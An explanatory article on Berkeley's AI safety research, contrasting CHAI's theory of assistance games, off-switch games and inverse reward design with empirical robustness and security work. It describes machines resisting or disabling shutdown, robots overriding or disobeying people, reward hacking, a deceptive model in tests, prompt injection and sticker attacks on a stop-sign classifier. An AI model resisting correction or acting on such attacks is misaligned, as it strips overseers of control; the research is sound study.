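# How Berkeley's empirical machine learning safety groups differ from the Center for Human-Compatible AI

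## The research groups and the problem they share

The University of California, Berkeley, has two traditions of research on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. One belongs to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016 and still directs. CHAI starts from a theory in which a machine does not yet know what people want and has to find out. The other tradition belongs to researchers who start from experiments on existing models, mainly Jacob Steinhardt, who works in statistics and computer science, and Dawn Song and David Wagner, who came to AI from computer security.

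"Empirical groups" is a label for the Berkeley safety researchers outside CHAI who work mainly by experiment. No organisation has that name, and it fits some of the work badly, because one of Song's projects produces mathematical proofs and CHAI also runs experiments. The two sides also share a laboratory and some students.

### A wrong objective and an unfamiliar input

Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car's software scores every manoeuvre by travel time alone. Running a red light then scores better than stopping at it, and so does a swerve across two lanes of traffic. Nothing in the car has broken. The software has found a good answer to the problem its designers wrote down, which was a different problem from the passenger's. Researchers call this reward misspecification: giving a system a measurable objective that differs from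 the one intended. (A "reward" is the numerical score that a learning system adjusts its behaviour to raise.)

The measurable objective is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure. CHAI's *Our Research* lists clicks, dollars and correct predictions as typical stand-ins, and says that no one knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into an optimisation problem.

Russell described the general pattern in October 2026, days after OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had behaved deceptively in tests. His interview appeared in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised it in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, a person states the result they want, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine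 works out actions that bring it about. This was safe enough in the laboratory. If a robot can only roll around one building, fetching visitors and driving to the lift, a person can foresee most of what an order will lead to. Nobody can do that for a machine that acts out in the world with a wider range of actions. Russell calls the result the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too.

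Russell thinks that, for powerful systems, trying to solve this problem by stating the objective more carefully is hopeless. According to InternetUA, he first used "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regrets the word, because people take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. CHAI's alternative is value uncertainty, which replaces the single fixed objective with an explicit probability distribution over what people want. A car built this way would account for the possibility that its passenger also cares about red lights, so it would have reason to ask or slow down when the answer mattered. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine must learn it while acting.

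The same car can also fail with a good objective. Suppose its camera software learned to recognise stop signs from photographs, nearly all taken in clear weather. A sign half covered in snow looks unlike anything in the training data, so the software labels it a billboard and the car drives through the junction. Someone who wanted a crash could cause the same error on a sunny day by altering the sign. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker.

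Robustness is easier to measure than what the passenger really wanted. A researcher can add blur, fog or snow to each photograph in a standard collection and count how many the model now gets wrong. ImageNet-C is a benchmark that works this way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The World Economic Forum's page on Dan Hendrycks credits ImageNet-C to him, and he was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he created it.

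The problems of the misspecified objective and the unfamiliar input combine when a machine has to learn its objective from data. Its model of people's wishes can go wrong in situations unlike those it learned from, just as the camera software did. Both sides at Berkeley work on this. In *Our People*, CHAI's directory, Steinhardt asks how an agent should make decisions when its picture of human values is only approximate, because the data were noisy or the model inadequate. He also wants to prevent reward hacking, in which a system exploits the differences between the reward it inferred and the true one. Ben Plaut, a research fellow at CHAI, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, and thinks that many safety failures are fundamentally failures to generalise correctly.

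### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI began in August 2016 with a launch grant from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* names Russell as leader and seven other investigators and collaborators. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley. The other four were computer scientists: Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan.

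The grant description also lists topics the centre might take up:

- learning what people value by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's goals from how they behave, with text and video as possible sources;
- objectives that contain terms nobody has fully defined, such as "health" or "death";
- the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited powers of calculation;
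- conceptual questions, among them how to trade one person's wishes against another's and whether values stay stable over long periods.

All of these concern the content of human wishes. Attackers and snow-covered signs do not come into it.

Ten years on, most of the founders are still on CHAI's faculty list, though Halpern is not. Russell is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS) at Berkeley and directs the university's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Abbeel and Dragan are also listed as EECS professors, and Dragan runs the InterACT Lab, which designs robots and other systems that must coordinate with people. Griffiths has moved to Princeton. Selman is listed at Cornell, and Wellman and Singh Baveja at Michigan. Some entries are badly out of date (the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's still lists her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming), so the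 directory is better evidence of who belongs to CHAI than of what else they now do. For instance, the founders' entries mention no current work for companies, though some other members' entries do.

Newer Berkeley members have extended the centre's work beyond robotics and decision theory. Emma Pierson develops machine learning methods for studying inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang uses AI to study human behaviour and public health. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist, works on recommender systems, the software that picks the next article or video. Problems with maximising clicks arise routinely in these systems.

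CHAI describes itself as "devoted to re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles" and says it develops theory, runs experiments, educates the public and advises on policy. A proof that an AI system is beneficial needs stated assumptions about the person, the machine and what each of them knows. This is why much of CHAI's work starts with a small formal model and only later, if at all, moves on to large neural networks.

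### The empirical groups

Jacob Steinhardt is an associate professor of Statistics and EECS at Berkeley. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce (Hertz Foundation, *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*), a nonprofit laboratory launched in October 2024. Transluce builds open-source tools for examining the models of frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable systems. One of these tools is Monitor, an interface through which a user can follow and steer a language model's internal computations (SCAI conference profile, *Jacob Steinhardt*, 2025). This kind of work is called interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, using its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and its weights (the numbers fixed in training) as well as its answers.

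Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* describes Steinhardt's plan to build AI systems that discover and explain how other AI systems behave and where they might fail, along with ways to check the explanations without trusting the AI that wrote them. Checking is the hard part, since an explainer that is itself a neural network may be wrong in ways its users cannot see.

Although Steinhardt is on the empirical side, he gives his goal as making the "conceptual advances" that machine learning needs to be reliable and aligned with human values. Schmidt Sciences words this as "conceptual and empirical advances". He argues that the field needs to rethink both its theory and its experiments, because theories of statistical generalisation do not cover extreme changes in circumstances, and accuracy on one fixed distribution of test data reveals little about robustness. Much of this could also appear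 in a CHAI prospectus, but the work he has produced is different. In *Jacob Steinhardt*, LawZero credits him with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda that he wrote with several colleagues, and with the design of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of what language models know.

Dawn Song is a professor of computer science and co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence. She built her reputation in computer security, where researchers assume an intelligent adversary, and her listed interests now begin with AI safety and security. One of her current projects is the clearest exception to the "empirical" label. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*, she is developing AI tools that write software along with a formal specification of its security and a mathematical proof that the code meets it. Despite the similar wording, "provably secure" differs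 from CHAI's "provably beneficial" because engineers can often write down what secure code must never do, while CHAI exists because its founders believe nobody can specify what people want as completely. A second project, listed in Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song* under a programme on trustworthy AI, concerns the safety of systems of several interacting agents.

David Wagner, also a professor of computer science at Berkeley, has worked on the security of software and smartphones. Dark Reading's *David Wagner* lists generative AI first among his current subjects. In *Security for Large Language Models*, a talk on work by many Berkeley researchers, Wagner (2024) sorted the dangers by the model's role. A model may be the target of an attack, a tool people use to attack others, or a "fool" that accidentally weakens security because people rely on it where they should not.

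His doctoral student Sizhe Chen works on attacks against the model itself. According to NVIDIA's *Sizhe Chen*, Chen studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. The attack works through the input, so it can succeed even when the agent's objective is sound. Chen designs training methods to help models resist these attacks, and tests the methods against attackers who adapt to the defence.

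Dan Hendrycks took his doctorate at Berkeley, with Steinhardt and Song as advisers, and produced benchmarks there including ImageNet-C, MMLU (with Steinhardt) and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Afterwards, as TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* recounts, he founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that is not part of the university. He was still its executive director in June 2026, when the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced that Kim would take charge of its research mission and strategy.

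### One laboratory

CHAI and much of the empirical work belong to the same umbrella organisation, the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR). BAIR describes itself in Robohub's *BAIR Blog* as having more than two dozen faculty and over a hundred graduate students, and names "human-compatible AI" as one of the themes that cut across its fields. Dragan helped found BAIR and serves on its steering committee. Mark Nitzberg is both CHAI's executive director and BAIR's head of strategic outreach. On the empirical side, Steinhardt lists BAIR among his affiliations in MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, and Chen is a BAIR student. BAIR (2026) listed AI safety among the fields of that year's doctoral graduates without dividing it into schools of thought.

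The two sides also overlap in CHAI's own directory, which lists Steinhardt and Song as affiliates. It lists Hendrycks as an alumnus who was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022, although neither of his advisers was on CHAI's core faculty. Of the three professors on the empirical side, only Wagner is listed as neither faculty nor an affiliate. The two sides also publish together. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* includes a 2025 paper with Dragan on how an attacker can combine several individually safe models to do harm.

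Membership is therefore a poor way to tell the two traditions apart. Stated aims are a somewhat better guide, and the kind of work each group usually produces is better still.

| Group | Stated aim or main interest | Usual object of study | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | To re-found AI on "provably beneficial principles" | A machine that must act without knowing exactly what people want | Theorems and algorithms |
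| Steinhardt's group | Conceptual and empirical advances toward reliable machine learning aligned with human values | The behaviour and internal workings of trained models | Benchmarks and interpretability tools |
| Song's group | AI safety and security, including provably secure code | Models, agents and software under attack | Attacks, defences and, more recently, tools that prove code secure |
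| Wagner's group | Security for generative AI | Language models that read text from untrusted sources | Attacks and defences |
| Center for AI Safety (Hendrycks) | To reduce "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence" | The abilities and hazards of current models | Benchmarks and policy advice |

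## Assistance games, 2016 to 2018

CHAI's founding theory comes from three papers that appeared between June 2016 and November 2017. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley graduate student, was first author of all three. He wrote them with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, and Smitha Milli joined them for the last. Each paper sets up a small mathematical problem and works out what an uncertain machine should do.

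### A game in which only the human knows the score

The theory grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998. An IRL algorithm assumes that the behaviour it observes is at least roughly the best available, and infers the reward function (the rule for scoring each situation or action) that would make it so. This suggests that a simple way to make a robot helpful is to have it watch a person, infer the person's reward function, and adopt that function as its own.

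*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to give a robot its goal. The first is that a robot that watched its owner every morning would learn to get coffee for itself, when the owner would rather it fetched the coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes people behave as they would if no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee quickly and well in front of a silent robot teaches it poorly. It would be better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, and the robot should be able to ask what the steam button does.

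So they turned the problem into a game for two players, a human and a robot, and named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Russell now calls it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
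- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R whose value depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ;
- a starting distribution P₀ over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The first state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward. The robot can base its choices only on the states and actions it has seen so far. The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, because they get more reward when the robot is better informed.

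Games in which several players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, and the general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In CIRL the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a complete plan of the form "if θ is this, do that". Because the coordinator does not know θ, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The hidden state is the world state paired with θ, which makes |S| × |Θ| possibilities. The robot therefore needs to keep only the current state and its current probability distribution over θ,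 not the history of the game.

With five human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has to choose among 5¹⁰ plans, nearly ten million, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their method also works when the human is less than fully rational. A more awkward problem is that the optimal solution assumes the two players agreed on it beforehand, and nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies.

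Their toy example about office supplies shows why it can be worthwhile for the human to teach the robot. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then takes one turn alone and can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own turn is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she likes the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she considered only her own turn, she would do so only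 when θ was exactly 0.5.

They saw the same effect in a simulation of a robot moving around a grid. For each of 500 randomly drawn reward functions, a simulated human took either the highest-scoring route (the "expert") or a route chosen to be informative (the "teacher"). In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was, while the teacher visited both good areas. Robots that watched the teacher did better on every measure. They also did best when they expected the human to be slightly unreliable. If a robot expected the human to act perfectly, many different reward functions predicted the same route, so it could not tell them apart.

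### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody has given it an instinct for self-preservation. As Russell (2017) put it in conference slides, it is hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead. Safety researchers want machines to be "corrigible", a term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats their definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Soares and colleagues tried adding a term to the machine's goal to compensate it for being switched off. At best, they got a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two other approaches. One builds a machine that behaves as if shutdown could never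 happen, and the other is CHAI's, which relies on the machine's uncertainty about its goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The robot has some act in mind, and its value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene, for a payoff of U;
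- announce the act and wait, so that the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0);
- switch itself off (0).

Suppose the robot believes that an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, which is worse than the 0 from switching off. If the robot instead defers to a perfectly rational human, she allows the act when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice one time in five, she blocks some good acts and allows some bad ones. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than acting at once or switching off.

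If the robot's confidence in +10 rises to 0.95, acting at once yields an expected 8.5 and deferring to the same fallible human yields 7.4, so the robot overrides her.

| Robot's confidence that the act is worth +10 | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

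With this fallible human, the robot waits when its confidence is between one third and eight ninths. It switches itself off below that range and acts without asking above it. At a confidence of 0.95, it would wait only if the human erred less than about 9.5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. Deferring helps because the human's decision is free information that reveals whether U is positive. This works only if the robot treats the decision as evidence about U. If it models the decision as random, waiting has no advantage. Suppose it expects the human to allow the act 60% of the time regardless of the act's value. Waiting then yields 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot does better to switch itself off.

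A one-in-five error rate is a simplification. In the paper, the human allows an act of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is, so her mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. With β = 10, she would wrongly block the +10 act about 27% of the time and wrongly allow the −20 act about 12% of the time. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

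Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human allows the act, so π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with the act's value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is more uncertain and the human's judgement is better, and worth less when the robot's best guess is strongly for or against the act and she is likely to overrule it.

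A sensible person would sometimes want the override, provided the machine has good grounds for its confidence. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be quite sure that it should drive there safely, and the child can't judge its driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

Designers cannot solve this by making every robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected oversight to become harder to ensure as machines faced more complex decisions.

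The basic result has held under more general assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human with limited rationality who sends the machine messages about her preferences. They also found that the machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

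### Inverse reward design

The off-switch game assumes an uncertain robot without explaining where the uncertainty comes from. In practice, an engineer usually writes down a reward function, and the robot takes it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

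"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot does well when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Then it meets lava, which she never considered, and drives straight in because her reward function gives no sensible score for lava. A robot using inverse reward design would reason that a reward function penalising lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's test maps, so it could not infer from her choice of reward function whether she wanted it to avoid lava.

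The formal assumption is that a designer tends to choose rewards that work well in training. If w* is the true reward and w̃ the one she wrote, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where a higher β means a more competent designer. The robot inverts this with Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution over w*. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written, so the researchers approximated it. One approximation has an intuitive reading: the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then pretends that it watched an expert behave that way β times, and applies ordinary IRL. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, uses the same assumption, and adds that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly.

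Even if a robot represents its uncertainty about the reward correctly, it must also use that uncertainty when planning. A robot that maximises its expected reward behaves exactly as if the average of all its candidate rewards were certain. The researchers had it plan for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards, so that it avoided anything that might turn out to be terrible.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, measuring how often the robot drove onto lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but on the test maps the lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava as if it were the target, while the inverse reward design robot went to the target that both sensors recognized.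 In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and Alice's reward came from a regression on samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot began reasoning about the reward.

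Lava is also an unfamiliar input, like the snow-covered stop sign. A robustness researcher would typically try to make the classifier recognise more such cases. Inverse reward design instead makes the robot treat its scores as unreliable outside the conditions in which Alice tested them, without changing the classifier. This makes the robot too cautious. As the researchers admit, it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. They thought it would be better for the robot to go back and ask. Their method also used only linear reward functions and assumed that designers make random errors, when real designers probably repeat the same ones.

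### Russell's three principles

Russell brought these ideas together for general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

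CIRL includes all three, through the shared reward, the hidden θ and the robot's learning from what the human does. Russell uses "behaviour" to mean much more than demonstrations. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he includes commands, requests, inaction and even the artefacts and institutions that people have built.

The principles predate the book. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell wrote of human "values" where he later wrote "preferences", and added that the machine may never become completely certain about them. He also wrote that the machine should have no innate desire to protect itself. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires robots to preserve themselves. He considers that law unnecessary because a robot that serves its owner's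 preferences already has a reason to avoid damage the owner would regret.

The principles rest on Russell's criticism of how AI researchers define intelligence. They took a reasonable definition for humans, that intelligent action is action that achieves one's objectives, and applied it to machines. Russell argues that people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. This standard model would survive as a special case, for tasks such as games and puzzles whose objectives someone can write down completely. His main present-day example of a badly chosen objective is the software that selects posts on social media. He argues that software designed to maximize clicks learns to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

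Researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but most still assumed that it knew its objective. This assumption is mathematically justified if the machine can never learn more about its objective, because it then loses nothing by replacing all the possibilities with their average. The justification no longer holds if the machine can receive more evidence. In the off-switch example, a robot that uses only the average values the act at −2 and switches itself off, which is worth 0, although asking a rational human would have been worth 6.

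Russell also lists problems the theory does not yet solve. A real machine would affect many people whose wishes conflict, and some of them may wish others harm. Preferences change over time, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve the wishes a person has in 2022 or those they have in 2035. A machine could also nudge people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

### People who do not act on their preferences

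The approach depends on inferring people's preferences from their actions, but people often act against their own preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a mistake and loses. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

His answer is that the machine needs a realistic model of how people think, including their limited ability to calculate and their habit of breaking big goals into smaller ones. The founding papers used a much simpler model, in which people make random mistakes that become rarer as they become more serious. Part of this simplification is harmless. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that acts on whichever preferences make the human's past orders most likely. They proved that it chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone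 the human is. But the proof covers only random errors, and they acknowledged that real people do not err in this way.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) took the objection further. It argued that a person who spends the day writing and deleting the same article does not necessarily want to do that, so someone has to decide how the machine should interpret such behaviour. The designers no longer have to specify the preferences themselves, but they still have to get the rule for inferring them right the first time. Russell replied that needing only the rule is real progress. He said that finding the square root of a trillion-digit number in your head is hopeless, but you can write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed that a rule for learning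 preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them, but denied that anyone knew a rule that would work.

Russell's square-root analogy shows why learning preferences may be easier than listing them, but human preferences lack the agreed definition that makes it possible to check a square-root algorithm. The founding experiments do little to solve this problem because all their humans were simulated. *Inverse Reward Design* lists studies with real people as future work.

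*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer from someone who acts as if the robot were not there, even if that person is perfectly rational. Suppose a person who wants coffee has one best move, going to the kitchen, and a person who wants a snack could equally well go to the kitchen or to a vending machine. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person walk to the kitchen, its confidence that she wants coffee rises only to two thirds, even if it assumes that she never makes a mistake. This is another reason why CIRL needs people to teach, because someone who knows that the robot is watching can choose an action that shows what they want.

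### A prior that excludes the truth

If a robot's starting beliefs, its "prior", give no probability to what people actually want, no amount of evidence can correct them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed how easily such a prior can remove the robot's incentive to defer to people. MIRI supported the work.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and can advise the machine. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the machine score the risky act as 2 or 54 instead. A machine with the error scores the risky act above the safe one in both cases, so the human's advice doesn't change its choice. It therefore takes the risky act when the act is worth −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected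 value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human advises.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey that either. Carey then tried building in obedience directly:

- A machine that always obeys a shutdown order restores a positive average of 0.9, as long as it cannot avoid the situation in which the order could reach it. If it can, the faulty machine does.
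- A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly.
- A reward exactly equal to what the machine would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button costs it something. If avoiding the button brings even a tiny gain, the failure returns.

The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* still holds, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are correct. Carey objected that people want an off switch precisely for the occasions when something in the machine is wrong. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the prior or the reward function were badly mistaken. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

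CHAI's own researchers had already found a milder version of the problem. Milli and colleagues asked when a robot should disobey an order. A robot that infers a person's preferences using a correct model of what she cares about does at least as well as one that follows every order, and it does better if she sometimes gives bad orders. Over time it learns to obey only the good ones. If the model is incorrect, the result depends on the error. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to but still outperforms one that always obeys. If the model instead omits a feature she cares about, the robot treats orders based on that feature as mistakes. It then disobeys too often and may do worse than a robot that always obeys.

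"Should Robots be Obedient?" proposes two remedies for a robot whose model of human preferences may be missing features. One is to give the robot more features than it seems to need. The other is a trial period to test the model. A single order is nearly always consistent with some set of preferences, so a robot with an adequate model should almost always agree with the first order it gets. In simulation, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how often its model would have agreed with each one taken alone. If agreement was poor, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

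Carey found a gap in the trial period too. Suppose the machine cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. When the human orders the good one, the machine records an action that it expected, so its model passes the test perfectly. If the good action is shutting down, the machine could pass the trial and then ignore every shutdown order. The test catches missing features, but it relies on the rest of the machine's model being sound. Milli and colleagues claimed no more than this, and concluded that for now robots should "err on the side of obedience".

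### A machine that has finished learning

MIRI's main objection, set out in *The problem of 'fully updated deference'*, concerns a machine that learns as intended. An uncertain machine defers to people because they know something about its goal that it does not, but it can learn this by observing them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it will still be running when it has finished learning.

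In the off-switch example, the robot could have a fourth option, which is to disable the switch, study people until it knows whether the act is worth +10 or −20, and act only if it is worth +10. If its confidence that the act is worth +10 is 0.6, and studying people doesn't reduce the value, this option has an expected value of 6. That equals the value of deferring to a perfect human and is nearly twice the 3.2 from deferring to one who errs one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness. In their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

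If the robot has learned people's real preferences, its independence may do no harm. The danger is that it learns the wrong ones. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Once it asks and they tell it their favourite colour is red, it no longer needs their input.

Russell answered that such a machine could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips. With a broad prior, the machine would stay uncertain and keep asking permission and acting cautiously. He also denied that "keep observing" is a way around the off switch. Nobody needs to object to observing that is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine has a reason to let people stop it, as with any other act.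 He thought a small error would not matter much either. A machine whose goal was 0.1% off, in the sense that people still got 99.9% of the available value, would probably serve them far better than their own unaided efforts.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine can stop asking before it is certain, once the expected loss from gathering more evidence exceeds the expected gain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expected that, under any rule people currently know how to write, this average would be so far from what they value that maximising it would destroy everything they care about.

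MIRI's page also discusses a possible solution: making the machine believe that it can never learn its true goal by observation. But the machine defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects that goal, in which case it can learn the goal from their behaviour. The two sides therefore agree about what happens in the off-switch game but disagree about whether anyone can write a prior broad enough to include what people want and a learning rule good enough to find it. According to the page, as of 2017 MIRI knew of no formal proposal for this that critics had not immediately rejected.

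## Robustness and security, from 2017

While CHAI was working out how an uncertain machine ought to behave, Song, Steinhardt and their students were collecting mistakes that existing models already made. Their way of choosing problems has changed little since. They find a failure, build a test to measure it, and see whether a larger model or a different kind of training reduces it. Safety researchers can then leave alone the failures that ordinary progress fixes and work on those that persist or get worse.

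Researchers can do this work without a theory of human preferences, but they need tasks with undisputed right answers, such as deciding whether a picture shows a stop sign.

### Stickers on a stop sign

By 2017, researchers knew they could make an image classifier fail by changing a photograph so slightly that a person would not notice. They call an input that an attacker has designed to make a model fail an adversarial example. It was less clear whether these attacks would work on physical objects. A camera may not pick up a pattern too faint for people to see, and a real object, such as a sign, looks different from every distance and angle.

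Song and colleagues at several other institutions therefore altered the sign itself. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used software to search for a pattern of black and white stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The software tried each pattern on many views of the sign so that the result would not depend on a single view. The stickers had to fit within the sign, because an attacker doesn't control the background, and look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

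The classifier could distinguish 17 common American signs and got 91% of its test images right. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the altered sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. The classifier classified it as a speed limit sign every time. A pattern that looked more like ordinary graffiti worked in 10 of the 15. The researchers then fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame of the video. The stickers caused the wrong reading in 84.8% of those frames. The classifier made no mistakes on the same drive past a clean sign.

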